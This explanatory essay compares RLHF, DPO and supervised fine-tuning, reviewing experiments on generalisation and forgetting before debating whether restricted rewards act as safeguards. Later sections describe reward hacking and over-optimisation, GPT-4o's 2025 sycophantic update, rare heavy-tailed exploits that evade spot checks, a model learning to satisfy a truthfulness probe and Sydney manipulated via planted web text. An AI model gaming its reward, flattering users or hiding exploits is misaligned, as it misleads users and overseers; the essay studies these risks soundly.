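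The objection to the first explanation shows only that the samples contain no new facts about the labellers. A model with limited capacity and a limited number of updates could still gain from applying the information in the comparisons to the summaries it actually writes, which may not resemble the fixed pairs.

### A simple reward narrows the search

Swamy and colleagues favour explaining the difference by a generation-verification gap, meaning that judging a response is simpler than producing one. They illustrate this with a maze, where a reward model only has to learn that paths reaching the exit without crossing a wall are better than all others. A policy has to learn which way to turn in every cell, which takes far more examples.

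Neural networks tend to learn simple functions from less data than complicated ones. If the true reward is simple, the reward model learns something close to it, and the RL step returns a policy that is optimal for a simple reward. RLHF in effect searches only the policies that are optimal for simple rewards, while offline training searches all policies. A further theorem shows that restricting offline training to the policies that are optimal for a chosen set of rewards gives the same result as RLHF with that set, provided the network can represent those policies.

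The restriction is hard to impose without RL because a local reward model is made of next-token probabilities, and the best choice of next token depends on how the rest of the response will go. Such a model behaves like the Q-function in IQ-Learn. Turning a Q-function into a policy takes one line of algebra, but turning a reward for complete responses into a policy requires solving the full RL problem. A network that fits a local reward therefore has to learn something like a Q-function from the start, which is harder than learning a reward for complete responses.

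Several experiments agree with this account. A reward model much smaller than the policy was nearly as good at choosing the best of several summaries as one of the same size, and a much larger one was no better. This suggests that judging summaries is the simpler task. The account also predicts that the advantage of online training should vanish where judging is no simpler than writing, and two tests bear this out:

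| Test | Offline DPO | Online DPO on top |
|---|---|---|
| Two-word summaries, win rate | 21.9% | 23.2% |
| Overlap with a hidden reference summary (ROUGE-L) | 0.354 | 0.352 |

Writing a two-word summary takes little planning, so it is about as simple as judging one. ROUGE-L measures how much of its wording a summary shares, in order, with a reference that the model can't see. A judge that predicted this score exactly would have to memorize every reference, and could then write out the reference as its summary.

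The result of the two-word test has another possible explanation. The team sampled at a temperature of 0.1, which makes the most likely words even likelier, so many of the 25 two-word summaries were probably identical. The best and worst of them may differ too little for the model to learn anything. The ROUGE-L test is also ambiguous, because a reward model that cannot predict the hidden references gives poor feedback no matter why it fails to predict them.

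The account also implies that the advantage should disappear with unlimited comparisons, because the data would specify the right policy everywhere. In a test using anywhere from a small fraction of the dataset to all of it, the gap stayed at roughly 10 to 12 points. Swamy and colleagues conclude that even the full dataset of about 93,000 comparisons is far too small to determine the policy. That is possible, but the result is also consistent with a gap that would never close.

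The theorems compare two ways of learning from preference data, and the experiments use SFT on demonstrations only as a starting point. The 30-point lead of online DPO over the SFT model isn't evidence about the form of the reward, because the SFT model was never trained on the preference data. Swamy and colleagues expect a similar argument to hold for demonstrations. This is mathematically possible, because fitting a restricted reward to demonstrations leads to a different policy from SFT. Whether that policy is better depends on whether the restriction matches what people care about.

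### Other accounts of the implicit reward's weakness

*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) offers a direct alternative to the generation-verification account. It attributes the weakness of implicit rewards to their heavier reliance on superficial features of wording. An implicit reward is a sum over particular tokens, so training on "Yes, certainly" does not automatically raise the score of "Of course". An explicit reward model computes its score from the network's internal summary of the response, where paraphrases tend to lie close together.

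The paper also disputes that an implicit reward has to learn to generate in order to judge. Suppose the reference model gives a correct proof a probability of 10⁻¹² and a flawed one 10⁻⁹, and training moves these to 10⁻¹¹ and 10⁻¹⁰. With β = 1, the implicit rewards are 2.3 and −2.3, so the model ranks the proofs correctly even though it would almost never write the correct one. Judging with a log ratio only requires the probabilities to move in the right directions, so the difficulty of generation can't by itself explain why implicit rewards judge badly.

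These accounts lead to different predictions. If wording is the problem, implicit rewards should do worst when test responses phrase familiar content differently, even on tasks where writing is as easy as judging. If the generation-verification gap is the problem, implicit rewards should do worst on long tasks that require planning. The summarisation experiments varied the length of the task but not the phrasing, so their results don't distinguish the two accounts.

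*Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025) proves that when the reward model or the policy is misspecified, meaning unable to represent the truth, the better method depends on which one it is. If the reward model must give B and C the same score but the policy can be anything, DPO can learn that labellers prefer B to C and RLHF can't. If instead the policy is limited, RL can use an accurate reward model to find the best available policy overall. DPO has no separate reward model and fits the comparisons in its dataset as closely as the policy's limits allow, which may produce a worse policy.

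The paper finds a second gap, caused by limited data. When the true reward depends on only a few features, learning the reward first can take far fewer comparisons than learning the policy directly. This supports the idea of a simple reward without assuming anything about how hard responses are to write. The paper's experiments used only small models.

### Card games and navigation under new rules

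Direct comparisons of SFT with RL usually use an automatic check as the reward, so they are only indirect evidence about RLHF. They also differ in whether both methods learned from the same source of responses, which matters a great deal.

In the best-known comparison, *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (2025), Chu, Zhai and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-Vision-11B on a card game in which the player combines four numbers to make 24, and on navigating city streets. Each task had a text version and one with images. During training, the jack, queen and king all counted as 10, and the model gave compass directions when navigating. The test used new rules, which were stated in the prompt. The face cards counted as 11, 12 and 13, and the model had to say "left" or "right" instead of giving compass directions. The table gives success rates for the card game and the percentage of correct steps for navigation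 under the new rules.

| Task | Before | SFT | RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards, text | 11.5 | 3.4 | 15.0 |
| Cards, images | 11.2 | 5.6 | 14.2 |
| Navigation, text | 80.8 | 1.3 | 91.8 |
| Navigation, images | 35.7 | 2.5 | 45.0 |

SFT and RL started from the same checkpoint, which had already had some SFT, and used equal compute. SFT trained on one ideal answer per prompt, while RL trained on the model's own attempts. When an attempt failed, a checker described the failure and the model could try again. In the text card game, RL improved performance under the new rule by 5.99 points with ten attempts, but by only 0.48 with one.

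To test whether the training data caused the poor generalisation, Chu and colleagues also ran SFT on card-game records that included errors and the checker's messages. Performance under the new rule still fell, and they concluded that SFT itself was the cause. The test shows that adding errors and feedback to the prompts isn't enough, but it doesn't show whether SFT would have generalised if trained on successful responses from the RL-trained model. In text navigation, performance fell from 80.8% to 1.3%, probably because the model kept answering in compass directions, which a demonstration set that never used "left" or "right" would encourage.

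In these experiments, RL without any SFT first failed completely on the text card game because the base model's rambling answers earned no usable reward. RL also could not fix a checkpoint that SFT had already overfitted to the training rule.

### Forgetting and distance from the starting model

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) measured how much a model forgets while learning a new task. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with SFT and with RL on mathematics, science questions and tool use, and tested it on unrelated benchmarks. The RL runs used GRPO with a reward of 1 for success and no KL penalty. They trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the best trade-offs each method achieved between learning the new task and keeping old abilities. RL improved performance on the new tasks with almost no loss elsewhere, whereas SFT reached similar scores only with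 considerable forgetting.

Both methods used the same prompts, but the responses again came from different sources. The SFT answers came from DeepSeek R1 for mathematics and GPT-4o for science, both of which write quite differently from a small Qwen model. A toy task separated the effect of the method from that of the data. A small network was shown images of digits and had to name any digit of the same parity, so many different policies were perfectly accurate. SFT on arbitrary correct labels caused more forgetting than RL. SFT on labels from the RL-trained network caused as much as RL, and SFT on the correct labels closest to the network's original behavior caused less.

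The KL divergence between the original and the trained model on the new task predicted forgetting, whichever training method was used. A curve based on it explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in the toy task and 71% in the language models. The team also compared four training methods on the science questions. A version of RL that trained only on the model's own correct answers behaved like GRPO, while an offline method with negative examples behaved like SFT. The difference therefore came from training on the model's own samples, not from the negative signals.

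Shenfeld and colleagues explain this with a theorem that, for a reward of 1 or 0, policy-gradient training converges to the fully successful policy closest to the starting model. With a flexible network, that policy is the filtered model. But in the proof, each round of training fits the successful samples exactly, while ordinary RL takes one small step at a time. In the three-response example, where B and C pass and A fails, the filtered model gives A 0%, B 75% and C 25%. Small policy-gradient steps on the logits raise the probability of common successes faster than that of rare ones, so by the time A has fallen to 1.6%, B is at 93.5% and C is at 4.9%.

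This weakens the claim about the exact end point more than the claim about distance. The KL divergence from the reference model is 0.97 for that policy and 0.92 for the filtered model. SFT on demonstrations of C would produce a model that always answers C, which has a divergence of 2.30. RL stays fairly close to the starting model, but its answers become less varied during training.

Chen and colleagues found that SFT on the starting model's own correct responses caused more forgetting than GRPO. This is harder to explain, because the target of such data is the filtered model. The reason may be that the dataset is finite. Repeated passes over a few responses per prompt push the model towards those particular responses, while RL keeps drawing new ones.

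### Comparisons that change the SFT data

*Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) objects that many SFT-RL comparisons don't separate the effects of optimisation, data and the base model's ability. It also notes that many studies measure whether training damages old abilities, which is a different question from whether a new skill transfers to other tasks. Chu and colleagues test transfer by changing the rules, while the forgetting experiments test damage.

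Part of RL's advantage may come from the prompts it effectively ignores. Because GRPO scores responses relative to one another, the model learns nothing from a prompt when all the responses succeed or all fail. With eight responses per prompt, some succeed and others fail 99% of the time on a problem the model solves half the time, but only 8% of the time on one it solves 1% of the time. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) applies the same filter to SFT for models that read images and text. It samples eight responses per prompt to estimate difficulty, then trains on either the medium prompts alone or the easy and medium ones. The ordinary SFT and GRPO runs used for comparison train on the full dataset from which these prompts are selected.

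RL and supervised fine-tuning are harder to compare on open-ended tasks, because good demonstrations are expensive. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) trained Gemma-3-12B-IT to correct its own false statements. They fitted probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activations, to predict whether a claim was false and whether a correction had fixed it. They then used these predictions as part of the RL reward, which cost about a ninetieth as much as having a larger model check each correction with web search.

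The complete system made 58% fewer false claims than the original model. Only 10 points of that came from the trained policy making fewer false claims in the first place. Another 35 came from the model writing more accurately after corrections were inserted into its text, and 13 came from the corrections themselves. Because the comparison is with the original model rather than with SFT on the same corrections, it doesn't show what RL added over SFT. It does show that a model's activations can contain enough information to judge a claim even when the model gets it wrong, which is similar to the assumption behind the generation-verification account.

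Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) made the most thorough attempt to match the data between RL and SFT, in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics problems and tested it on twelve benchmarks in other subjects, such as science and planning. RL with GRPO raised the average score on those benchmarks from 33.8 to 43.8. They then ran SFT on the same problems, with responses from either the larger Qwen3-14B or the RL-trained model itself.

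With one correct response per problem, both versions of SFT matched RL roughly on mathematics but fell behind on the other subjects. Responses from the RL-trained model transferred better than those from the larger model, and a mixture with 70% from the RL-trained model did best. But RL had sampled eight responses per problem, so Hou and colleagues enlarged the SFT dataset in steps:

| What SFT matched | Size of dataset | Result on other subjects |
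|---|---|---|
| Problems that RL solved at least once | about 10,000 | Better than one response for every problem |
| Number of correct responses in RL | about 39,000 | Slightly below RL |
| Total number of responses in RL | about 138,000 | About equal to RL |
| Total number, 90% from the RL-trained model and 10% from Qwen3-14B | about 138,000 | Better than RL |

In the larger datasets, about 98,000 of the 138,000 responses ended in a wrong answer, and adding them still helped. Hou and colleagues suggest that wrong answers often contain correct intermediate steps. They also had a language model label the method used in each solution and found 138 methods, most of them rare. Larger datasets covered more of the rare methods, and models trained on those datasets used these methods more often on other subjects.

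Formatting failures may explain some of the original gap. On the multiple-choice test MMLU-Pro, the RL-trained model scored 45.7%. Models trained with SFT on one response per problem scored 19.4% when the responses came from the RL-trained model and 1.1% when they came from Qwen3-14B. Most MMLU-Pro questions have ten options, so 1.1% is well below chance. The SFT models were probably failing to state their answers in the expected form, which is a real failure to transfer but gives little evidence about their reasoning.

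These experiments matched the number of responses, and the best datasets came mostly from the RL-trained model. This makes them a fair test of how well SFT can fit a policy, and the results agree with the toy task, in which SFT copied an RL-trained network without extra forgetting. However, someone had to run RL to produce that data. The results show that SFT can reproduce most of what RL achieves, and sometimes improve on it, once the right responses exist, but not that SFT could have found those responses from the original model.

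## Is a restricted reward a cost or a safeguard?

A developer who can choose any reward can train policies that the demonstrations do not specify. But if the reward is wrong, training can move the model towards responses that nobody wanted, whereas SFT would have kept it near what the demonstrators wrote. People who work on AI safety disagree about whether the benefit or the risk matters more.

### Aiming for the best response

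The case for an unrestricted reward is that when a model acts for people, they want the output that looks best given everything the model knows. A random draw from human writing is rarely that output. On this view, Korbak and colleagues are wrong to treat collapse onto one response as a defect in itself. A model that finds the shortest path through a maze should give that path every time. A developer who wants ten different suggestions can reward variety directly, for example by scoring each attempt on whether it solves the problem given that the earlier ones failed.

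The KL penalty then becomes a tool for training rather than part of the goal. It keeps the model exploring and slows the policy's changes enough for developers to collect new judgments and retrain the reward model. The reward model only has to be reliable on texts the current policy generates, not on every possible text.

This argument is strongest for behaviour that people can check but not demonstrate, since the best response may look nothing like existing human text. It depends on overseers eventually being able to give good feedback on hard requests too, such as asking the model to tell the truth about questions the overseers can't answer.

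### Staying close to existing text

The other side doubts that overseers will ever learn to judge truthfulness reliably. If they don't, staying close to existing data is one of the few protections against training on their mistakes. In Bayesian terms, the reference model is the prior and the reward is the evidence, so someone who distrusts the reward should rely more on the reference model. The reference model already contains much of what people know and value, so the reward only has to adjust it. A reward model that works on fairly ordinary text is also easier to build than one that works on any text.

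*Conditioning Predictive Models* treats a pretrained model as a predictor of what would appear in data collected from the world, and proposes getting useful work out of it by choosing what it has to predict, such as the results of a research project one year after it began. It calls this the safest known way to elicit human-level and slightly superhuman abilities, partly because prediction is a simple objective, which makes training more likely to produce a model that really pursues it. The main danger it describes is that the model may predict text written by another AI, possibly a malign one.

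In *Interactions with other approaches*, the part of that work on fine-tuning, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues add that a predictor can describe the work of people more capable than any it has seen, whereas there is no reason to expect pure imitation to exceed the people it copies. A predictor still can't produce what no conceivable human could, so restricting the reward does give up some capability.

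They are less sure that RLHF leaves a predictor intact. A reward for helpfulness might produce a model that predicts a helpful AI, or one that predicts an AI pretending to be helpful, and both would score equally well. They suggest tying the reward to a definite condition. People estimate the probability that a response has some property, and the reward is the logarithm of that probability. With β = 1, the optimal policy is then the reference model conditioned on the property, as in the earlier example of inoffensive text. If 10% of the reference model's responses have the property, no response can become more than ten times as likely as before, whereas an arbitrary reward has no such limit.

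### When a higher score stops meaning a better response

Over-optimisation results from reward hacking, behaviour that exploits an error in the score. Lambert explains that it is common with any external scoring function, including programs that check answers.

A small example shows the usual course. A reference model writes a good summary 10% of the time and a poor one 89.9% of the time. The remaining 0.1% are bad summaries that happen to fool the reward model. The scores are 2 for a good summary, 0 for a poor one and 4 for one that fools the reward model. The formula for the optimal policy gives:

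| β | Good summaries | Summaries that fool the reward model | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 10% | 0.1% | 0.20 |
| 2 | 23% | 0.6% | 0.49 |
| 1 | 44% | 3% | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 58% | 32% | 2.45 |
| 0.25 | 3% | 97% | 3.93 |

The average score rises all the way down the table, but quality rises and then collapses. Stiennon and colleagues (2020) found the same pattern in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*. As they weakened the KL penalty, the reward model's estimate of quality kept rising, while human raters' preference for the summaries rose a little and then fell.

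*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao et al., 2023) studied this more systematically by training policies on an imperfect proxy for a "gold" reward model, which stood in for people. Hubinger and colleagues stress the finding that, at a given KL distance from the starting model, an explicit KL penalty raised the policy's proxy reward but not its gold reward. This result may be sensitive to training settings. If it holds generally, it would explain why an explicit penalty often does little more than early stopping.

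A related worry is that RL is worse than filtering in this respect, even at the same score. Persuasive answers may tend to be true in the reference model because well-informed people write both. Filtering for persuasiveness then also selects for truth. RL changes the weights, so it could strengthen whatever makes answers persuasive and leave truth where it was. At the optimum of KL-regularised RLHF this can't happen, because responses with equal scores are all multiplied by the same factor:

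E_{π*}[ q | r = s ] = E_{π_ref}[ q | r = s ]

where q is true quality and s is any score. Answers with a given score are on average exactly as good as they were in the reference model. So the optimum is no worse than filtering at a given score, and what matters is which scores it favours. The worry still applies to actual training runs, which often have no KL penalty, or a network that cannot represent the optimum.

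A more recent error of this kind reached a product in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users to an embarrassing degree. Lambert, drawing on OpenAI's account, writes that a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings outweighed the primary rewards. The update did well on offline benchmarks, and users in A/B tests preferred it. Expert testers noticed that it "felt off", but OpenAI had no deployment test for sycophancy. Lambert guesses that RL always optimizes whichever objective is easiest to move.

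This counts against the view that frequent new feedback keeps a reward model accurate. The ratings came from people using ChatGPT, and users in the tests liked the result, so outdated feedback probably wasn't the cause. The problem was that a thumbs-up measures how pleased a user is, which is only loosely related to how good the answer is.

### Rare errors that defeat the KL penalty

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) treats the reward as true utility plus an error, and shows that a KL penalty gives no protection if the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that very large errors are relatively common. Some policies then earn arbitrarily high reward with no more utility than the base model. If the error is light-tailed, weakening the penalty lets the optimal policy reach arbitrarily high utility.

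Normally distributed errors are light-tailed. Suppose the score is the sum of quality and error, which are independent under the reference model and each normal with mean 0 and variance ½. The optimal policy then has an average score of 1/β and an average quality of 1/(2β). Only half of any increase in average score comes from better quality, but average quality keeps rising with more optimisation (smaller β).

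Now suppose an error larger than t has probability 1/t³, so errors above a million occur once in 10¹⁸ responses. A policy could copy the reference model 99.9% of the time and otherwise give a response with an error above a million. Its average reward would be about 1,000 or more, but its KL divergence from the reference model would be only 0.034. Raising the one-million threshold increases the reward proportionally but the divergence only logarithmically. If the errors were normal with standard deviation 1, the same policy would have a divergence of about 500 million.

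*Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty* points out that such a policy is hard to detect because it nearly always behaves like the base model. Someone who read 100 responses from the policy in this example would have a 90% chance of seeing nothing unusual.

The closed form for the optimal policy breaks down here because Z is infinite, and the objective has no maximum. SFT cannot fail in this way. Under the reference model, exp(r_SFT/β) averages to 1 (or less, if the demonstrators write things the reference model never does), and it follows from Markov's inequality that

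P_ref( r_SFT > t ) ≤ exp(−t/β)

Very high implied rewards are therefore always rare, however odd the demonstrations. RLHF under this reward has a maximum, which is p_demo. This is probably the most exact sense in which the restricted reward is a safeguard, though it rules out a runaway score but not a bad p_demo.

RLHF can get a similar guarantee more easily. A bounded reward, which Hubinger and colleagues recommend when a log-probability isn't available, also keeps Z finite. If scores run from 0 to 1 and β = 0.1, no response can become more than about 22,000 times as likely as it was before training. In the summary example with β = 0.25, capping the score at 2 raises the share of good summaries from 3% to 98.7%. But this requires knowing where to set the cap, and a cap of 4 would have no effect in that example.

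### Would good dialogues have been enough?

The dispute took a practical form when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. It was natural to credit RLHF with ChatGPT's success, since RLHF was an obvious difference from the original GPT-3. The opposing view was that supervised training on good dialogues would have had a very similar effect. OpenAI had already offered text-davinci-002, tuned with supervised data, and its successor text-davinci-003, tuned with RLHF, and the gap between them on similar tasks looked real but modest. On this view, ChatGPT impressed people because it was free, easy to use and built for conversation, and because few of them had noticed how much the underlying models had improved.

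The reply was that a chatbot should be judged by the worst answers hostile users can provoke, not by its average performance, and that it's hard to write demonstrations that prevent all of those answers. Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, is weak evidence for this. It became aggressive with users in early 2023, but the belief that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF was a guess. Sydney also repeated itself in ways that other models without RLHF did not, so poor training data may explain its behaviour. Its web search gave users an extra way to manipulate it, by planting text for it to find.

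So we can conclude little from the episode about the average answer. For the worst answers, as in the example of dangerous medical advice, the algebra does favour a reward, provided the designer or the reward model can recognise such answers.

### SFT has a reward that nobody reads

None of this guarantees that SFT is safe. If the demonstrators flatter users more often than the reference model does, the implied reward favours flattery, as it did bullet points. A developer with an explicit reward model can check for this before training the policy by scoring pairs of answers that differ only in flattery. With SFT, the reward is never written down, so there is no reward model to query before training. The developer can afterwards compare how much training changed the log-probabilities of the two answers, but has to think of flattery first. Having an explicit reward did not prevent the problem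 in the GPT-4o case.

Inspecting the examples themselves does not fully solve the problem either. Balcells Obeso and colleagues (2026) showed in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* that training data can pass a safety screen and still make a model misaligned.

Hubinger and colleagues think SFT is "basically fine" when its data resemble pretraining data, because it then continues the same kind of prediction. They worry that fine-tuning on a model's own outputs could teach it to predict AIs rather than people. They also worry about selecting examples by some criterion other than how well they represent the world, because the selected data no longer correspond to any real process that could have produced them, and it becomes unclear what the model is learning to predict. Ordinary demonstration sets may also have this second problem, since the ideal answers that labellers write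 to instructions are quite unlike most text on the web.

The loss also protects less than it might seem to against outputs that no person would write. A model that copies the demonstrators 95% of the time and otherwise writes such outputs has a forward KL of only 0.05, but its reverse KL is infinite. Hubinger and colleagues make the same point about pretrained models, which produce many outputs that no human would. They suggest that the reduced variety under RLHF could be good for safety if it stops a model from saying things people wouldn't say. This is nearly the opposite of the usual complaint about mode collapse, and the reduced variety helps only if human approval is a good guide to what people would say.

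### Filtering brings the errors back

Filtering or weighting the data by a reward passes on the reward's errors along with the preferences it captures. Hubinger and colleagues consider fine-tuning on samples selected for high reward "essentially the same" as applying the RL update directly. With exponential weights, the two methods have exactly the same target policy. For the summaries, the targets of weighted SFT are therefore the policies in the table above, including the one at β = 0.25 that exploits the reward model's errors 97% of the time.

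A threshold can do much better. Keeping every summary that scores at least 2 produces a dataset that is 99% good, because the filter ignores how far a summary exceeds the threshold. Stricter selection loses this advantage. If the trainer keeps only the best-scoring of 16 samples, 80% of the dataset is good and 1.6% consists of bad summaries that the reward model scores highly. With the best of 1,000, the share of these bad summaries rises to 63%.

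Decision transformers offer finer control because a user can ask for a score of 2 instead of the highest score available, which in this example avoids the bad summaries altogether. Hubinger and colleagues see this as an advantage over ordinary RL. But they warn that a careless user can just as easily ask for a reward far above anything in the training data, and nobody knows what the model will do then.

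SFT can also pass on these errors without a filter. Training on the outputs of an RL-trained model, which worked well in the experiments by Hou and colleagues, copies any reward hacking in those outputs. The SFT model may still be easier to examine than the RL-trained one. If RL used a probe on the first model's activations as its reward, that model may have learned to satisfy the probe rather than to be truthful. SFT doesn't train the second model to satisfy a probe, so a probe fitted to its activations might be more trustworthy, even though both models write the same text.
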